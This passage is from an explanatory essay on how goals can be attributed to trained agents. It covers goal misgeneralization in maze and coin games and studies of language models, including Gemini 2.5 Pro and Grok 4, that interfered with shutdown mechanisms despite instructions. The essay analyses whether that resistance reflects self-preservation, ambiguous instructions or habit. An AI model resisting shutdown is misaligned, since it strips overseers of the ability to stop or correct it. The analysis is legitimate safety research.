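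The training also gave the agent little incentive to skip spare keys. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduced the value of later rewards by only 2 per cent. Even a planner that could identify spare keys would lose little by collecting a few.

The choice of mazes makes a large difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the same game and compares a reward for chests alone with one for both chests and keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the best behaviour is nearly the same under both rewards. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it differs, because an agent that is also rewarded for keys should make long detours to collect them before it opens the chests.

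Langosco and colleagues used this method in another game to distinguish between two possible goals. An agent had learned to fetch a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end. It might have been heading for the wall or moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports the explanation that its goal was to move right.

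The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to correct the policy during training. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Someone who took those values for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there. An inner representation of what is valuable therefore meets the plan standard only if it determines what the agent does.

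### Language models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on simple tasks, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. One explanation was that the models sought to preserve themselves. Another was that the instructions were ambiguous, because a model had to finish its task and accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing.

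These explanations overlap. A model that gives the task priority over the shutdown instruction may keep itself running in order to finish the task. Staying on is then a subgoal, but a narrow one that lasts only as long as the task. This would differ from aiming to survive in every situation, whether as a final goal or as a means to many goals. The experiments have to distinguish these cases.

The most direct control is to make the order of priority explicit. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's setting. From the model's written reasoning, the interpretability team concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting shutdown.

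This is good evidence that Gemini's behaviour depended on its understanding of the instructions, because the behaviour changed as we would expect from the written reasoning. The control doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that gives way to a clear instruction, but it is evidence against a preference strong enough to override one, at least in this setting.

According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* (2025), Palisade told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. This stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade's researchers thought neither survival behaviour nor ambiguous instructions could fully explain the resistance. Ambiguity about which instruction comes first looks like an especially inadequate explanation for Grok 4. Its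 resistance still doesn't show that it aims to survive, because a strong learned tendency to finish tasks would produce the same behaviour.

A larger study from 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. It found large differences between models, and the results also depended on the strength, clarity and position of the shutdown instruction. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than in the user's message. Neither explanation fits this result well. If a model sought survival for its own sake, there is no obvious reason why the instruction's position would matter, and if it were merely unsure about priorities, it should, if anything, give more weight to the developer's rules.

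The study's title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, which suggests applying the dependence standard to the task itself. If a model stops resisting once it finishes the task or someone cancels it, staying on was probably a means to completing the task. If it still resists with nothing left to do, a more general aim becomes more plausible, though a habit carried over from similar situations could look the same. Changing the priority of the instructions leaves the task in place, so it tests only whether a clear rule can override the reason for staying on.

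### Whether the label matters

Suppose an agent blocks its off switch in a situation that its designers have tested. The harm is the same whether the agent wants to survive, needs to stay on for its task, or just has a lookup table that pairs this situation with blocking the switch. The designers know what it will do in that situation and can refuse to use it there without deciding which description is right.

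The descriptions imply different behavior once the situation changes. If somebody moves the switch to another room, a planner that needs to stay on may follow it there. An agent that uses a lookup table will take the action listed for the new situation, if there is one. An agent with a habit of blocking things that look like switches may block a harmless light switch and ignore an off switch with an unfamiliar shape.

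These cases also call for different remedies. An engineer can keep the lookup-table agent at the locked door out of A just by rewriting the table's first entry. A learned habit may need more varied training. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and training on mazes with spare keys might similarly correct the agent that collects keys. If a planner wants the key only to get through the door, unlocking the door will stop it from going for the key, but blocking the way to A may send it looking for another one. Unlocking the door won't stop an agent that wants the key for its own sake.

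Stating priorities more clearly worked against shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro but not in Grok 4. If Grok 4 resists in order to finish its task, cancelling the task first might help, but it probably wouldn't if Grok 4 resists out of habit or has other reasons to stay on.
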